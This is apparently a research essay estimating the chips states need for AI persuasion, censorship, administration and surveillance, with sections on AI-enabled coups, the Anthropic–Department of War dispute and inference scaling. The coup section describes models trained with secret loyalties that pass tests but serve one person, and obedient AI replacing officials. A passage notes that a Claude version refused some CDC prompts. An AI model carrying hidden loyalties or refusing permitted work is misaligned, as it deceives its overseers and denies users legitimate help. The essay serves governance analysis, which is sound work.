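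People's time would be much more expensive than the chips. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 14 minutes from each of 50 million people would cost £140 million a day, while 6,300 H100s at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost less than half a million dollars a day. A government could avoid paying people by building the chatbot into an app they need for something else, but people who have no choice may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers.

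### More words or a better model

Hackenburg and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

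Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

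One experiment comes close to separating inference from training. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They also tested a restricted AI that wrote only about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted one tied with them. The restriction did not change the models' training, so the AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from writing more and faster. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

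The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both humans and AI, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false. A propagandist could therefore gain by making more claims without ensuring they are accurate.

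But the gains from extra text diminish. When the AI wrote about five times as many words, it made three times as many claims, and its effect rose from about 10 points to about 14. The first 10 points depended on the model's training, since the restricted AI matched coached champions while writing no more than they did. A government that ran a much weaker model on more chips might not reach 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only models they regarded as frontier systems, so their results don't show how much less persuasive a small or older model would be.

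Propagandists seem interested in models less capable than the best ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists state propaganda institutions among the users that Anthropic caught misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have made those models harder to misuse.

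The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A government would probably need to repeat the conversations, and a large inference capacity could help it do that. It isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get tired of them.

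### What a model can do in a government office

An official deciding on a permit reads the application, finds the relevant facts, compares them with the rules and writes a decision. A language model can do much of this in a single call. The office's software gives it the file and the rules, and it returns a summary, a score or recommendation, and a draft letter. An official then corrects or signs the draft, unless the government lets the system decide alone.

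Governments have automated the scoring step for years. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, discusses the Dutch system SyRI, which scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, and a child-welfare system in Gladsaxe, Denmark. It cites SyRI as a case where members of parliament learned of secret scoring only after leaks. Such scores need almost no computing. Weighing 1,000 facts about each of 50 million people takes about 10¹¹ operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

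China has begun using AI to read and draft documents. Ryan and colleagues found that officials in Beijing are pushing courts to use AI for basic paperwork and for recommending judgments and sentences. They describe a chain of AI systems that runs from policing through the courts to "smart prisons", with the Chinese company iFlyTek as a major supplier of the language models. They worry that these systems will entrench discrimination and make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

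Court files are long, but processing them doesn't require many chips. A 300-page file contains about 200,000 tokens, so one H100-equivalent could process 200 such files a day. If a court also wanted the model to compare each file with fifty earlier cases of the same length, the same chip could handle only about four files a day.

### Clerks per chip

To estimate how many clerks' work a chip can do, we assume that a clerk handles 20 permit applications a day. We also assume that, for each application, the model reads 9,300 tokens of forms and rules and writes a 700-token decision.

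- 20 cases × 10,000 tokens = 200,000 tokens per clerk per day
- 40 million ÷ 200,000 = 200 clerks per H100-equivalent

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for what it calls "digital workers". It assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens would then match 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, one person's working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily total would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

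Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. That is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, far fewer than the 200 clerks in the permit example. The total has probably risen since, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers in the world in early 2026. It assumes each one writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day. One of its methods starts from AI companies' revenue, so that method measures the work customers pay for, which can be much less than the chips could do.

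The table applies these different workloads to a country of 50 million people with 500,000 officials who do paperwork.

| What the model does | Tokens per clerk per day | Clerks per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents for 500,000 clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each of 20 files once and drafts a decision | 200,000 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Matches the speed of human thought | 240,000 | 170 | 3,000 |
| Writes continuously during office hours | 2.9 million | 14 | 36,000 |
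| Works through tasks as an agent | 0.8 million to 8 million | 5 to 50 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Inference compute can replace clerks only for work that the model can do. Epoch AI stresses that people can still do many tasks that current systems can't, however much inference compute those systems use. For example, if a model can't tell forged documents from real ones, running it on more chips won't enable a permit office to use it to detect forgeries.

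The contracts for police cameras and the school in Yanqi list the chips, whereas OpenAI's accounts of propaganda count operators and posts. When a buyer names only the model, the model's size still sets a minimum number of chips. The nine H100s needed to hold DeepSeek-R1 in memory, for example, could process the permit files of 1,800 clerks. Most counties have far fewer files than that, so a small office may have far more computing capacity than it needs.

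### Why agents could use the most

An agent works on a case in many steps. It might look up an applicant's tax record, notice that an address doesn't match, search another register, draft a question to a different agency and revise its decision. Suppose it takes 30 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens of documents and adds 2,000 tokens at each step. If the software saves all the intermediate results, the case takes 70,000 tokens, seven times as many as reading the file once. If the agent has to reread the growing record at every step, the case takes about 1.2 million.

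At 8 million tokens per clerk per day, the 500,000 officials in the table would require 100,000 H100-equivalents. Running a general model on one frame every ten seconds from every camera would take fewer, about 75,000, if the country had as many cameras per person as the United States. The camera estimate assumes a smaller model, which makes administration look somewhat more demanding by comparison. But police can do most of their camera work with small vision models, while no substitute that uses as little compute exists for an agent that has to track down records and reason about what they mean.

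Administrative work also has no natural limit. A censor is done after reading every message, but an agent can always check another record or investigate another person. Suppose a government wanted a file on each of its 50 million citizens, and each year put as much research into each file as a human investigator could do in a full working day. Agents would need between 4 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year, which 2,700 to 27,000 H100-equivalents could supply. For this kind of control, a government with ten times the chips could investigate ten times as many people, or do ten times as much research on the same people.

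Replacing clerks with AI agents might not save a government money. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour's software task at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A government that pays its clerks $5 an hour could therefore spend more on an agent than on the person it replaces. Using a single call to read a permit file would cost about ten cents, even if every token were charged at the output price of $10 per million. On cost alone, a government would use single calls for routine files and save agents for the cases it cares about, but it might pay extra to use agents more widely because, unlike clerks, they can't refuse an order.

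## When does an advantage in training matter for control?

The chip counts so far apply to a government that already has a model that can do the job. If only a few countries or companies can train a good enough model, they can influence what everyone else can do with their own chips. How much that matters depends mostly on the task.

### What it costs to train a model for routine control

Suppose the police train a face-recognition network on 50 million photographs and go through the set 20 times. The forward pass takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, as in the camera calculation, and the backward pass brings the total to 3 × 10¹⁰. In training, an H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the rate inferred earlier from GPT-4's training run.

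- 50 million photographs × 20 passes = 10⁹ images
- 10⁹ images × 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁵ seconds, or 28 hours on one H100

A text filter with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, would take about twice as long. A censor can also fine-tune an existing language model, which means briefly continuing its training on examples of the task. The table assumes a million 500-token posts that reviewers have already judged and a rental price of $2 to $3 per H100-hour.

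| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition network | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 28 | $55 to $85 |
| Text filter, 100 million parameters | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 56 | $110 to $170 |
| Fine-tuned model, 10 billion parameters | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 28 | $55 to $85 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | $2,300 to $3,400 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 5 × 10²⁶ | 460 million | $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion |

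These are rough figures for a single successful run. Small networks often leave a large chip partly idle, and developers usually train several versions. But even a hundred attempts at fine-tuning Llama would cost only about $300,000. The labels would probably cost more than the chips. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to judge a post, a million posts take 8,300 hours. Governments and large platforms often already have labelled data from identity-card registers and the reviewers they employ.

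A lead in frontier training gives a government almost no advantage in recognising faces or filtering text. A government can fine-tune an existing model for these tasks with little compute, but only because someone else has already trained that model. Meta used about 30,000 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B as a censor would need to adapt it. A government without large clusters depends on others to publish good models, and on how soon they do.

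### How long a government has to wait

A state that relies on open-weight models currently doesn't have to wait long for them to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. The gap in scores was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months.

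Suppose a new closed model is the first that can follow coded speech between dissidents. A government that relies on open-weight models would get that ability about four months later and keep it permanently. The next improvement would also arrive four months late, but a regime that expects to govern for decades can tolerate that delay.

Epoch AI dates models by their release, but developers can use a model internally before then, so people inside the company have a longer lead than the four-month average. Companies could also stop publishing weights, although nobody can recall those already released.

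Open-weight models seem to lag closed ones by somewhat longer in hacking. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the most capable open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed closed models by four to seven months. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On "cyber ranges", which require a longer series of steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's earlier internal evaluations. However, GLM-5.2 had not caught up with two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

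Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive hacking tasks and found a similar lag for open-weight models, 5.7 months, as The Decoder reports. It measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured rate of progress, that gain would otherwise take about ten months. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, which isn't certain, a government could make up for its lag in hacking by using five times as much inference compute on each target.

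### Where an older model may not be enough

Training better models can make software harder to break into, though it doesn't make faces harder to recognise. Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, said in May that Anthropic's Mythos was particularly good at finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news article. If software companies use the best models to repair their products, they may already have fixed most of the flaws that an attacker can find with a model seven months older. That would protect dissidents who use a well-defended foreign email service, but it would do less for people whose phones no longer get updates, who are already easier targets for the police.

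Long investigations are also difficult because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right and can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task correctly in 37 per cent of cases. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. This example exaggerates the difference because real agents correct some of their mistakes, but AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further behind on longer tasks is consistent with it.

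More inference can make up for a weaker agent when success is easy to recognise. If an agent has a 37 per cent chance of hacking into a system on each attempt, ten independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the hacker knows when he has got in. An investigator who wants to know which of 300 people organises a protest network could get several different answers from ten attempts and have no way to tell which is right. A better model would help the investigator more than extra attempts would.

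Better models also reduce the number of people a government needs. The 500,000 clerks in the permit example decide 10 million cases a day. If a model replaced them and got 1 per cent of the cases wrong, it would make 100,000 mistakes a day. If one person can find and correct 20 mistakes a day, the government still needs 5,000 reviewers. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce that to 500. A faction with a few hundred supporters can't find 5,000 reviewers, though a government that already employs half a million officials easily can.

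### How AI could help a small group seize power

Coups usually need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who process the new leader's decrees. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems that surpass the top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. The people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

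One argument is that a few people inside an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to a model that can plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. They could use it until they were strong enough to take over. They would need a lead in training, because their advantage would disappear once everyone else had a similar model.

Insiders would need much less inference. By the Epoch AI estimate described earlier, OpenAI's chips in late 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people. One per cent of those chips could do the work of about 70,000 people, with an uncertainty range of 4,000 to 3 million. Insiders could also run the new model on the cluster that had just trained it.

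It is unclear whether such a lead would last long enough. If open-weight models catch up in four months and rival companies sooner, the plotters have little time, and their opponents will soon have comparable tools for defence. But *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with one of the three researchers, includes automated AI research and the speed of progress among the risk factors. A company whose models do most of the research on their successors might gain a lead of much more than four months.

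Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve one person when it matters. An army or ministry would install the model without knowing about this loyalty. The plotters need control over the training process. They may not need much extra compute, since the change could take about as little as the fine-tuning above, but their model has to be good enough for other institutions to choose it. They need hardly any inference compute of their own because the victims supply it. A country with more inference capacity would be more exposed, since more of its offices could run the compromised model.

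Auditors might discover the loyalty before anyone installs the model, and engineers who took part might talk. The plotters would also have trouble knowing whether the loyalty worked, because they can't rehearse a coup. But a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The main open questions are how reliably a developer could build in such a loyalty and how reliably an auditor could find it.

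The last part of the argument is that military and government leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them, leaving no one who might refuse. This needs both training and inference compute. The model has to work with very little supervision, which may require frontier training. Using agents to do the paperwork of 500,000 officials would take 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, by the earlier estimate for a country of 50 million. A head of state who can use an open-weight model wouldn't need to train one from scratch, since fine-tuning it to obey him would cost very little.

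| Part of the argument | What the plotters need from training | What they need from inference |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | A lead over everyone else | A small share of one developer's chips |
| Secret loyalty | Control over how a widely used model is trained | Almost none of their own |
| Replacing people | A model that works with little supervision | Tens of thousands of chips, for as long as they rule |

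Replacing officials with AI seems the least likely to happen quickly. Computers can't make arrests, so the plotters would also need loyal police, robots or drones, and robots and drones take time to build. Officials would see their jobs disappearing while they could still object. With no people left to intervene, the plotters would have to trust that the AI was loyal to them.

These obstacles are smaller for an elected leader who slowly dismantles checks and balances, one of the routes Davidson describes to Wiblin. Such a leader already has police and tax offices, and can replace reluctant officials a few at a time with year-old models. His main limit would be inference compute. A private group that wants to build its own AI-controlled forces, another of Davidson's routes, has a much greater need for better technology than the state's. Training therefore matters more to a faction than to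 a regime. But a country's total training compute wouldn't reveal the danger from a faction, because that depends on who controls the leading training runs and whether anyone checks their work.

Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, shared access to frontier systems, and rules against misuse within AI companies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers would make it harder for one developer to betray a government, but also easier for a government to replace a developer that refuses to help.

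### Anthropic's refusal

Whoever trains the best model can refuse to let a government use it. The clearest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated nearly all of them as undisputed.

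The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

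On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors to choose from. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the department already used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis.

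On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Talks continued, and on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

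Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different laws, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and violated the law on supply chain risks. But she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

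Anthropic lost in the other court, a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on September 25, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks. It did not require proof that the company had bad motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

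The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. The case was still open in late November.

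### What the two sides say it was about

The department denies that surveillance was the issue. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. He called "all lawful purposes" a simple request and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, Common Dreams reports. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

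Anthropic answered that "lawful" isn't a sufficient limit, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about Americans, which a model could then combine into a file on each person. Anthropic also said that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no role in operational decisions.

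The two sides disagree even about what Anthropic wanted. Michael said in a court declaration that the company had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record, so his description is hard to accept without further evidence.

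### What the refusal cost the department

The refusal gave Anthropic very little control over the copies of Claude that the department already had. Anthropic's limits on how Claude could be used existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The Week, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the talks failed. If the department had been willing to break the contract, it could have tried to use Claude for surveillance too, and Anthropic might never have known.

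Training also gave the company influence because a developer can teach a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The Washington court upheld the supply chain risk designation, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

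Michael had also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, a worry close to the one about secret loyalties. Judge Lin pointed out that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model with opaque inner workings. Changing suppliers wouldn't remove that risk, since the department would then have to trust a different developer. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone can use it, and it would make sense to test Claude's replacement the same way.

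The department had alternatives. OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI within hours of the break with Anthropic. The department could also run an open-weight model on its own chips, where no developer could withdraw it. A model four months behind the best would probably be good enough for reading messages, or even for Patel's general model on every camera. Switching still takes time, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. But Anthropic's refusal seems to have limited the department's choice of supplier much more than the government's ability to carry out domestic surveillance. The department denied wanting a surveillance programme, so there is no abandoned project that would show the refusal's effect more directly.

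Mythos is better evidence for the importance of training. The government kept discussing the model with Anthropic after declaring the company a risk. The National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy it in April, according to news reports that the court cited. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its hacking abilities. Officials apparently didn't want to do without a model that seemed unusually capable.

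Developers could deny a government an ability for longer than a few months only if all the leading ones refused at the same time and nobody published the weights of a comparable model. Even then, a government could try to force a company on its own territory to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do. Foreign governments usually can't force American developers to cooperate, so a joint refusal by those developers would affect them more, at least until open-weight models caught up.

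## Can a chip stock be divided into training and inference at all?

A government with 100,000 H100s could use them to train a model close to the frontier, or to run an existing model for its police and censors. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds:

- 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

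That is more than half of what Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 took. If the government instead runs a model with 10 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP:

- 4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁹ tokens per second
- 2 × 10⁹ tokens × 86,400 seconds = 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens per day
- 1.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.4 billion people = about 120,000 tokens per person per day

This is about a novel's worth of text for each person in China every day, forty times as much as the 100 daily messages in the earlier censorship example. Counting the government's chips wouldn't show which of the two it was doing.

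The 120,000 tokens are an upper limit, mainly because chips write more slowly than they read. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a carefully tuned test in which developers of open-source software for running language models ran a DeepSeek model on servers with eight H100s each, using separate servers for reading and writing. With 37 billion active parameters and 40 per cent utilisation, each server should process about 43,000 tokens per second. Each reading server processed 52,300, but each writing server produced only 22,300.

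Results from DeepSeek's own service are similar. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the service used an average of 227 servers with eight H800 chips each, according to a company note reposted by the cloud provider Atlas Cloud. Excluding input it had already processed and stored, it handled about 434 billion tokens, or 240 million per chip. That is about half of what 40 per cent utilisation would give.

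Larger models reduce the total much further. At the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day, the government's chips would supply only about 2,900 tokens per person a day, enough to read everyone's messages about once.

### The same chips at different hours

DeepSeek used 278 servers for inference at the busiest time, and it moves some of them to research and training at night, when fewer people use its models. A censor's workload would also fall at night, so a government could build enough inference capacity for the evening peak and train models on the idle chips overnight.

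Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the prospectus for its planned share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic doesn't explain in the prospectus how it decides how much goes to training, research or customers.

### Training by running the model

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial answers, blurs the distinction between training and inference even when the chips stay on one job. The model writes several answers to each problem, which is inference, and software or another model scores them. Each round of training changes the model, so it has to write new answers for the next round.

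Writing these answers, called rollouts, takes much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for long answers, over 90 per cent of the time in each training step. The paper's own smaller test found 49 per cent with fairly short answers and 58 per cent with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a round of rollouts from a leading model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

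However, most of the operations in this work may still be training. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as writing it, so rollouts account for only a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every answer. They take up a larger share of the time because, as *SortedRL* explains, memory speed limits them as it does an ordinary chatbot service. Chips that finish early may also have to wait for the longest answers. Some rollouts are useless too, since in one common method the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers get the same score.

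Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's initial training. If a developer spent half its chip time on reinforcement learning and 70 per cent of that on rollouts, its chips would spend 35 per cent of the training period running the model.

Rollouts differ from ordinary use. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a developer must wait for the slowest answers before finishing an update, whereas a chatbot can reply to each user separately. The rollout software must also calculate nearly the same probabilities as the training software, or the corrections will be wrong. But developers use the same inference software for rollouts and ordinary use, so a state that has learned to run models efficiently for its censors already has much of what it needs for reinforcement learning.

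### Buying ability with inference

Inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and ability, because a state can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the consequences depend on whether the extra compute goes to "inference-at-deployment", which helps the model answer a user's request, or "inference-during-training", in which the developer uses the model's answers inside the lab to build a better model.

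Ord, drawing on earlier work by Epoch AI, estimates that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in initial training. At the low end, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 100 times its usual inference to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The gains often level off after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude, though developers have been finding ways to extend them.

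The drawback of using extra computing at deployment is that it has to be repeated for every task. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. This would make stolen or freely published weights less valuable to anyone who wants to use them widely, since the weights come without the chips. A government that wanted to run its best analysis on every citizen would face the same limit.

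A government could instead concentrate its computing on fewer people. Suppose the government in the opening example uses 1,000 times as much computing on each of 100,000 people as on an ordinary citizen. That would take only about 7 per cent as much computing as routinely monitoring all 1.4 billion. Inference scaling therefore favours close investigation of a few suspects, although Ord expects it to help most where someone can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

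Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on published benchmark results. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He says the models with less training need 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, but by his token counts they need only 14 times as much. The difference in compute may be smaller still, because models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

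Additional tokens couldn't make up for every difference in training. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget Ruiloba Portilla examined, and in every period scores levelled off as the budget grew. He also compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. A state with an old model and plenty of chips could probably use them to improve routine work but not to catch up on the hardest tasks.

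In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi makes the stronger claim that training compute and ability no longer reliably predict each other. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. But o1 also reasons at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek replaced training with inference. Better training methods could explain the result equally well.

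A developer can use inference to make lasting improvements to its models. It runs a model for a long time on each problem, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones quickly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, then ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055.

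This is much less certain to work as well for language models, because many questions, unlike a game of Go, have no answer that a program can check. Ord noted in 2025 that no laboratory seemed to have managed it yet. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running models to a fixed benchmark score was falling about 73-fold a year at the median, which makes the method cheaper to try, but he couldn't tell from his data whether developers were using it. Where it does work, a state can use spare inference capacity to produce better models as well as more answers.

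### Research that never becomes a model

Training compute is also hard to isolate because published figures usually cover only the final run that produces a named model. Developers use far more compute on small experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took research spending from public filings by the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and from earlier Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they multiplied the estimated chip-hours needed for each company's released models by a rental price.

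| Company and period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

These shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The table also measures spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

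Adding up the training compute of a country's published models would miss most of the computing that went into developing them. That omission may matter less for a country that copies others. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. They cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax put a larger share of its compute into final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so the evidence that followers can skip experiments is weak.

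### How AI companies use their chips

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's split between research and inference was roughly even in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024. This yearly split can't simply be applied to the chips OpenAI had in December, because its stock grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025. The average was around 900,000. Half of that is 450,000, close to the 480,000 used in the earlier estimate of OpenAI's digital workers.

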